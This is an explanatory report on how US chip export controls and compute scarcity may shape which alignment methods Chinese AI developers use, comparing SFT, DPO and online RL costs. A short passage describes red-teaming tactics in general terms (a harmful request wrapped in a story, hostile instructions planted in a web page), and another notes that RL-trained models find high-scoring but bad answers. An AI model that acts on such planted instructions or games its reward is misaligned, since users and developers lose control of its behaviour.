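# How limits on computing power affect the choice of AI alignment methods in different countries

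## The chip restrictions and the alignment work that needs chips

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, which includes keeping them from doing harm. This work requires compute, which is chip time for training, running and testing models. Developers in different countries have very different amounts of compute, and China's shortage is partly due to US policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that those companies rent abroad. Some alignment methods need far more chip time than others. A developer with few chips might therefore favour methods that need less or skip some of the work, though it might also learn to run the more demanding methods with less chip time.

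### US export controls, 2022 to early 2026

The restricted chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. They perform many multiplications at once, and training or running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rule on such chips on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) describes that rule as covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the making of semiconductors. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide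 attention in early 2025, relied on H800s for both R1 and its predecessor V3.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits, which now covered the H800. It said the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own. A less noticed provision, which took effect a month later, requires a licence for exports to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the company is in another country. The bureau restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy restricted chips without a licence, but it could still rent time on chips that a Singaporean company owned.

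The next large step came in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on chipmaking equipment, including some equipment made in other countries. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it, an AI processor is idle much of the time. The memory controls affect Chinese chip designers such as Huawei as much as they affect buyers of Nvidia products, because Chinese AI chips need the same kind of memory.

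The US both tightened and loosened its chip restrictions in 2025 and early 2026. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide by tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had been selling China the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. That summer the government agreed to grant the licences.

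In January 2026 the US government went further and opened a route for exporting the H200, a much faster chip, to China. According to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials would now judge applications to export the H200 and comparable chips from the United States case by case, while shipments of the same chips from third countries still faced a presumption of denial. Under the strict conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

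The Chinese government then held back many of the chips that the US government had become willing to release. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the Chinese government urged companies to use home-grown chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it held some US licences. Part of China's chip shortage therefore results from Beijing's choice to build up a domestic chip industry.

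### The rule of November 2026

Renting had been legal because the bureau did not consider supplying computing capacity over a network to be an export. It published that opinion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip could stay in Malaysia while engineers in Hangzhou trained a model on it. Many members of Congress regarded this as a loophole, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to close it, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

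The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it came into force on 19 November. Under its central provision, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is from one of these countries. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

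The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), gives the threshold for a significant amount of computing power as 12,000,000 points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster into several small ones that share a network. A university group or a small company could still rent a few hundred chips, but 760 is very few for a company that trains leading models.

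Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products a user sees. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, can presumably keep renting chips abroad to rank videos, but its suppliers would need a licence before it trained a language model on those chips.

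A second provision affects developers with no Chinese connection. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, but exports to a Brazilian or Singaporean laboratory that wants its own cluster still need a licence.

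The first effects were commercial. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of computing power could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop, adding, "It sets everyone back in China." A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Both statements, which Kok and colleagues report, are warnings; neither company has announced a specific delay. Bankers also paused work on a US$480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

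Chinese developers trained nearly all the models they have released so far before these changes. Their published methods reflect a time when they could rent the best chips but not buy them. Models built under the new rule will take months to appear.

### How large the gap is

Stocks of AI chips are mixed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that Chinese firms would have access to about one million H100-equivalents in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues report this projection and also cite Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, who estimates that about 30% of these firms' AI compute comes from abroad. If both figures are right, the firms would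 have a little over three million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2026. This calculation is rough because the institute and Wang worked separately and may not count the same chips. The larger loss is probably the growth that the institute expected for 2027, because it was to come from data centres that now need licences to serve Chinese customers.

The Chinese government is forgoing the 600,000 H200 chips held up in Hong Kong. An H200 computes at the same speed as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so these chips come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the overseas capacity projected for the end of 2026.

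Estimates of Chinese developers' computing power that rely only on the official rules will be too low, because they leave out smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the smuggled stock would be on the order of a million H100s. Its computing power would be even greater if many of the chips are newer types.

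In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), put together, and OpenAI spent even more, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The ratio for the two countries as a whole would be smaller, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are far richer than MiniMax. The evidence on individual models is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train and that OpenAI's comparable o1 model took ten times as many, but it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

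Epoch AI thinks cleverness probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, because laboratories with more of it also have talented researchers and can copy published tricks just as easily. The most useful shortcut for a laboratory with less computing power is to train on the outputs of a stronger rival's model, which might shrink the gap severalfold but not close it. In April 2026, Epoch AI's "weak guess" was that the gap between the two countries had not changed much over time, and it listed cloud rental among the ways Chinese laboratories could continue to obtain more computing power. The November rule has since restricted cloud rental.

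Laboratories, including MiniMax and Zhipu, spend most of their compute money on experiments and comparatively little on the final training run of a released model. This matters for alignment because a team that wants to test a new safety method usually has to draw on the experimental budget, competing with everyone trying to make the model more capable.

The new restrictions will affect Chinese AI companies unevenly. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, since they invested early in data centres and hardware inside China. He considers start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Domestic supply offers little immediate relief, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year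 for the latest chips. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek are also among the companies best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so if scarcity weakens alignment work, the effects could spread well beyond China.

### How developers train and check a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model knows a great deal and writes fluently. Chips compute every prediction and adjustment, and pre-training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

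A pre-trained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as if the text came from an exam paper. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the model into something people can use. Most alignment methods belong to this stage.

Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The chips do the same kind of work as in pre-training, but on much less text. SFT teaches format and tone well, but it is less good at teaching which of two passable answers is better, because the model trains only on the answer it should copy.

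Preference training supplies that comparison. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. One answer gives the daily maximum and warns of liver damage, while the other gives only the number, and a human judge or another model marks the first as better. Developers collect many thousands of these pairs and can use them in two ways.

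One way is to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r$. Developers commonly assume that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels. The model can then score answers that no human has read. Chips are needed to train the reward model and then to run it on every answer that needs a score.

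The other way, offline preference training, doesn't use a reward model. The language model learns directly from the fixed set of pairs. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable, measured against a frozen copy of the model, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far. During training, the chips only process existing answers and don't have to generate new ones.

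In online reinforcement learning (online RL), a model trains on answers it generates itself. It produces a batch of answers, known as rollouts, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the adjusted model generates the next batch. Generating, scoring and training all require chips. Generation is often the slowest step, because a model produces one token at a time, and a single rollout may run to many thousands of tokens if the model reasons at length or operates a computer.

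Offline training uses answers collected in advance, perhaps from an older model or a different one, and works on the mistakes they contain. In online training, the model generates new answers as it trains, so the training can address its current mistakes, including ones it picked up an hour ago. This is the main argument for spending compute on rollouts. The argument against is that, with so many attempts, the model tends to find answers that score well without being good.

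Two other kinds of work examine a model, however its developers trained it. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might wrap a request for a poison recipe in a short story, or plant hostile instructions in a web page that the model will read. When people do this by hand, they only need chips to run the model being tested. When developers automate it, they also run one model that invents attacks and another that judges the results, possibly for millions of attempts. Developers often use the successful attacks as new examples in post-training.

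Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers run the model on chosen texts, record the signals between its layers, and look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, such as a signal that appears when the model writes something false. They may then alter the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers need chips to run the model while they record it, and some projects also use chips to train additional networks that break the recorded signals into parts a person can understand. This work requires access to the model's parameters, which anyone with enough chips can get by running an open-weight model.

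Each training method can improve a model's abilities or its safety, depending on what it is used to teach. SFT can teach a model to solve equations or to decline a request for a nerve agent, and a preference pair can reward tidier code or a franker admission of ignorance. The same is true of online RL. Epoch AI cites researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that broad reasoning ability typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so even laboratories with little compute will probably have to build the systems for it. The score in such training often comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. If a judge of harmful content replaces that program, the same loop on the same chips trains the model to be safe. A company might use thousands of chips for online RL on mathematics and code alone, and teach its model to refuse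 dangerous requests with a few thousand written examples.

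## Three explanations of what scarcity does to alignment work

A company may use little compute for safety training because it has no more to spare, because it has found a way to do the job properly with less, or because its managers think the job isn't worth more. Chinese developers, American policy analysts and visitors to the laboratories have argued for versions of each explanation, usually in disputes about whether US export controls work. They rarely mention particular alignment methods, so any prediction about DPO or red-teaming has to be inferred from their arguments.

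### The scarcity view

On the scarcity view, developers who lack compute choose alignment methods that need less of it and cut back on safety work. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes hearing this argument from Chinese developers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Several people said that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that chip restrictions leave them fewer resources for testing. They argued that the US government would let China have more compute if it really cared about safety.

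Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described how a compute shortage constrains a laboratory's work. Lin was speaking on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing that Tsinghua University and Zhipu organised. Lin said American compute might exceed China's by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that OpenAI and others put a great deal of it into research on next-generation models. At Qwen, by contrast, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", in the translation published in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The version in eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) has "daily demand" instead of "delivery requirements", so Lin probably meant mainly the compute used to answer users' queries.

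Other companies have the same trouble. Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, and demand for its coding service then overwhelmed its servers. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, the company had to cap daily sign-ups at 20% of their earlier level. A company that is turning customers away can make money by using spare chips to serve them, while a red-teaming run brings in none. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, toured most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and found them desperate for Nvidia chips. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it".

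None of this is direct evidence about safety, since Lin was talking about next-generation research and didn't mention safety. The remark supports the scarcity view only if safety work, like long-term research, runs on chips left over from serving users, and so shrinks when users take more. That is plausible for interpretability, which has no deadline, and for experiments with new alignment methods, but less so for tests that a regulator requires before a launch, because the company can't release the product without them.

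Scarcity also takes up engineers' time. Graylin notes that engineers at Chinese laboratories have to adapt each model to domestic chips because of the shortage. They can't spend those hours building safety tests.

If the scarcity view is right, developers with few chips should rely more on offline preference training than richer developers do, and should do less automated red-teaming and interpretability research. The difference should also grow after November 2026, as Chinese companies lose rented capacity abroad. Early reports are about delays. People who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters,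 in November, and the new restrictions could push it into 2027. But Z.ai was already late before the restrictions took effect, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. It is also unclear how delays affect safety work. A laboratory that releases half as often could test each model for longer, or it could skimp on tests because it is already late.

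### The adaptation view

In the same answer at AGI-Next, Lin then made nearly the opposite case. Lin said that rich laboratories waste GPUs and train many things that turn out to be useless. Poor laboratories have to design their algorithms and computing systems together to save chips, which rich ones have little reason to do. eWeek reported that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, made a similar point at the meeting, describing Chinese researchers as experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible". But Yao thought they still lacked the appetite for risk needed to invent a new approach.

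On the adaptation view, scarcity makes developers run the same methods more efficiently. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues that chip shortages "likely incentivized" many of the techniques that Chinese developers have published. Its examples include DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, a form of online RL that needs less computing power. It also credits a later DeepSeek design, sparse attention, with speeding up rollouts. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the post-training that turned its V3 model into R1, not counting the far larger cost of V3 itself.

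Anything that reduces the computing power needed to generate text also reduces the computing power needed for online RL, whatever the developer is using it to teach. This connects these engineering results to alignment, though Hugging Face doesn't make the connection itself. Its evidence that scarcity led to the techniques is mostly that they appeared after the controls.

Jin and colleagues looked for a similar shift in the research literature. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted online from 2022 to 2025 for work on saving compute, such as compressing models, fine-tuning only a small share of a model's parameters, or running models with less memory. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese output on these topics rose relative to American output. They describe the controls as "associated with" this change and don't claim to have shown a cause. Because they compare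 numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, the general growth of Chinese AI research would raise their measure even if Chinese researchers' interests hadn't changed. Their categories also don't separate alignment methods, so a paper on compute-saving fine-tuning could involve SFT, DPO or online RL.

Policy analysts have long debated the idea that export controls spur efficiency. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers have had to innovate with less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists "algorithmic adaptation", smuggling and gaps in enforcement among the reasons chips are not a permanent chokepoint.

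Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, rejected this reasoning in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argue that the efficiency gains would have come anyway. Over the preceding 12 years, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That makes 18 halvings, or a reduction by a factor of

$$2^{18} \approx 262{,}000,$$

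and most of it came before the controls existed. American companies also work within fixed compute budgets and build small, efficient models. Moreover, DeepSeek had acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls and trained V3 on H800s, so the controls had not yet had their full effect on it.

Ashley Lin and Heim add that if having less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This is their weakest argument, because a laboratory with few chips can invent a method that needs less compute and still fall behind when laboratories with more chips copy it. This seems to have happened with GRPO. Hugging Face quotes Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, crediting GRPO with speeding up RL research at most American laboratories.

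A developer with few chips can now use these methods, which matters more for alignment than why they came to need little computing power. A more important point from RAND is that scarcity limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and so how many discoveries it makes. A new safety method needs many trials before anyone knows whether it works, so this point supports the scarcity view even though Ashley Lin and Heim want tighter controls.

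The adaptation view predicts that developers with few chips will keep using online RL and that each run will need less computing power. Z.ai provides a small example of this kind of saving. On 23 November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and it says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion, The Business Times reports. The release came only four days after the new US rule took effect, so Z.ai must have developed the design before then.

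Graylin concludes that scarcity has become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". In Graylin's view, the controls hamper the best Chinese laboratories, but those laboratories have reorganised around the shortage, so tightening the controls would achieve less. This assessment dates from August 2026, when Chinese companies still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips through partners abroad. Much of the apparent adaptation therefore consisted of renting access to these chips, and the November rule will show how far better algorithms can take these companies without that access.

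### The priorities view

Some of what Graylin heard in Shanghai suggests causes other than a shortage of chips. Graylin reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation" and not as a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, with less attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The risk of humans losing control of advanced AI is largely missing from the laboratories' priorities.

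On the priorities view, rules, markets and beliefs about risk affect how much safety work a developer does more than compute does. Researchers who have never worried about losing control of AI, for example, won't ask for chips to study the problem. Lambert's visits support both this view and the scarcity view. When Lambert asked Chinese researchers about the long-term social risks of their models, far fewer of them had developed opinions than their American counterparts, and they saw their role as building the best model. Lambert attributes this partly to an education that discourages debate about how society should change.

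Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he says that some Chinese start-ups take comfort from being behind. By the time they release a model with a given ability, a comparable one from OpenAI or Anthropic has been in public use for months. If that model hasn't caused a disaster, the start-ups see little reason to think theirs will. Labenz's best guess is that both companies and officials see setting safety standards as the government's job. The government did this in 2023, when it delayed the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months while officials wrote standards.

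Paul Triolo, who reported on the same Shanghai conference as Graylin, thinks Chinese ideas about safety have matured a good deal. He points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported institute that trains large models and has built extensive systems for testing them. The laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem to work on throughout a model's development. His account is compatible with what Graylin heard, because Triolo is mainly describing research institutes and Graylin is describing companies. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a company's model before its release.

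If priorities matter most, giving Chinese developers more chips would do little to change their alignment work. If Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the companies would use them to serve customers and train more capable models. Companies with plenty of compute should also differ widely in their alignment work, because their priorities would determine how they used their chips.

Some evidence supports that last prediction. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. xAI, the American company that owns some of the world's largest chip clusters, scored 0.65 and failed. Z.ai and Alibaba did slightly better, with 0.88 and 0.87, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed. The reviewers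 criticised the three Chinese companies for "passive deference to regulation". Labenz found a similar pattern in how well companies guard their models against misuse, where most of the American lead over China disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded.

The overall grades are a poor test of whether chips matter, though. Many of the 37 indicators concern whistleblowing rules, company structure, published plans and positions on legislation, which a company can improve without chips. The grades for risk assessment are more relevant because they cover tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. All five American companies passed in this category, including xAI with a D-, while Mistral and all three Chinese companies failed. These results fit the scarcity view better than the overall grades do. They may also reflect disclosure, since graders have little evidence about a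 company that tests a model and publishes nothing.

### Who gains from each claim

The people who told Graylin that scarcity harms safety also wanted concessions from Washington. Their most frequent request was for the US government to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for. They also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. A laboratory that wants chips has good reason to say it would use some of them for safety. Graylin names none of these people and gives no example of a test that a company dropped for lack of compute. They may still be right, and they know their own budgets better than outsiders do. But their claim would be more convincing if one of their companies published how much of its compute went to safety testing and how that had changed.

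The adaptation view suits anyone who wants to sell chips to China, especially Nvidia, because it makes the controls look pointless. Hugging Face also has a stake, since Chinese models draw many developers to its platform. It reports that DeepSeek has more followers there than any other organisation, and that developers have made over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Chinese companies are in a more awkward position, because showing that they can manage without American chips makes it harder to argue that they need those chips to be safe.

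The priorities view helps supporters of export controls, because if more chips would not make Chinese models safer, withholding them does no harm to safety. Anthropic is one of these supporters. Jones (2026), a critic of the company's position, lists tighter controls on advanced chips among Anthropic's recommendations to the US government. Anthropic also sponsored the podcast episode in which Labenz ranked it and OpenAI ahead of everyone else on safeguards. However, Labenz paid for the trip to China and based the ranking on the work of two independent groups that had each tested the models, Concordia AI in China and FAR.AI in the United States.

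### Where the views part

The explanations differ on how much compute alignment methods use. Scarcity can push developers towards offline preference training only if that saves a meaningful share of their compute. Suppose that online RL for safety takes ten times as many chip-hours as DPO but still accounts for only 1% of the compute used to develop a model. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could easily run it, so if it chose DPO anyway, the reason would have to be something other than scarce compute.

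Developers' training practices are a more direct test, and many Chinese companies describe theirs in technical reports. If the companies with the fewest chips widely used online RL to shape behaviour as well as to teach mathematics and code, that would count against the scarcity view. A company that uses online RL for reasoning and SFT for safety would fit both the scarcity view and the priorities view.

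A method that runs well on Nvidia chips may run badly on Huawei's, so a simple comparison of how much computing each method needs could be misleading. Online reinforcement learning needs software that can both generate text and train the model on it. Lambert heard Chinese developers speak well of Huawei's chips for running finished models. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei chips before they risk moving the main part of pre-training. If that happens, the shortage of Nvidia chips will affect alignment training less than it affects pre-training.

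The hardest disagreement to settle is whether developers do little safety work because they lack chips or because they choose to. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that safety tests would add about a thousandth to the cost of training a leading model, which would make choice the likelier explanation, at least for testing. Comparing companies doesn't easily settle the question, because those that do more safety work may differ in several ways. Labenz found that established Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent do more of it than start-ups, and suggested both that they can better afford it and that they have more to lose by angering the government. The most informative cases are companies with plenty of compute that do few safety tests, or companies with little compute that test thoroughly. The November rule may provide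 another informative case, because it reduces the compute available to Moonshot and Z.ai without changing what Chinese regulators require of them. If their voluntary testing falls in 2027 while the regulations stay the same, lack of chips will be the likelier cause.

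## How much cheaper offline preference training is

In a simple calculation, DPO, the standard offline method, needs a tenth as many operations as a common online method, and its advantage in chip time is even larger. Much of this advantage disappears if the developer first has to produce the preference pairs. Offline training also gives worse results on some tasks.

### RLHF with PPO

The classic online method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a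 reward model on the rankings.

The last step is online RL, which needs four models. The policy is the model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step began. The other two are the reward model and a value model, which estimates at each token the score the finished answer will get.

In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the reference model calculates the probability of each token. The training program subtracts a penalty from the scores where the policy has drifted from the reference model, then compares the result with the value model's estimates. It makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. The program also corrects the value model so that its estimates keep up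 with the changing policy.

The aim of all this is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the policy writes, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many prompts and answers. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores too highly.

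The policy and the value model take up the most memory because both change during training. For each, the chips must hold the parameters, the planned adjustments, running averages of past adjustments and many intermediate results. The other two models only read text. A value model as large as the policy doubles the training work, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI avoided this by starting the value model from a reward model with only 6 billion parameters.

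In InstructGPT's RLHF, the online RL stage (PPO) took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second. That is about twelve times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning but under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same aim without a reward model, a value model or any new answers. They began with a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the expression above is

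$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Calculating it would take far too much computation because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so the formula seems unusable in practice.

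Rafailov and colleagues then turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The usual formula for a judge's preference contains only the difference between the two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms involve only the policy and the reference model. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the labels, in the same way as others would fit a reward model. For each pair, the training program tries to make this quantity, the DPO loss, as small as possible:

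$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\right), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the worse one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, which has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen copy. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less probable training has made the answer. $\beta$ has the same role as before, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

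At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero, $\sigma$ is one half and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the better answer 148 times as probable as before and the worse one 1/148 as probable. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the bracket becomes $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, $\sigma$ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, raising each token's probability by only 2.5% is enough to make a 200-token answer 148 times as probable.

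DPO gives the most weight to response pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### The cost of one prompt

Let $N$ be the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token, and let $T$ be the number of tokens in each answer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that a model needs about $2N$ operations to process a token. Training on the token takes about $6N$ operations, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes another $4N$.

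A preference pair contains $2T$ tokens. DPO takes $12NT$ operations to train the policy on them and $4NT$ to run the reference model over them, for a total of $16NT$.

The online method in this comparison is GRPO, which compares answers within a group and so needs no value model. Each token takes $2N$ operations to generate with the policy, $2N$ to process with the reference model, and $6N$ for training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same count of $10N$ per token. With 16 rollouts for each prompt, the total is $160NT$, ten times as much as DPO. Some developers leave out the reference model, which would reduce GRPO's total to $128NT$. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this lower count of $8N$ per token.

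The difference in chip time is larger than the difference in operations, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they are a quarter as efficient when generating as when training, the $32NT$ operations of generation take as long as $128NT$ operations of training, and GRPO's total comes to the equivalent of $256NT$, or 16 times as much as DPO.

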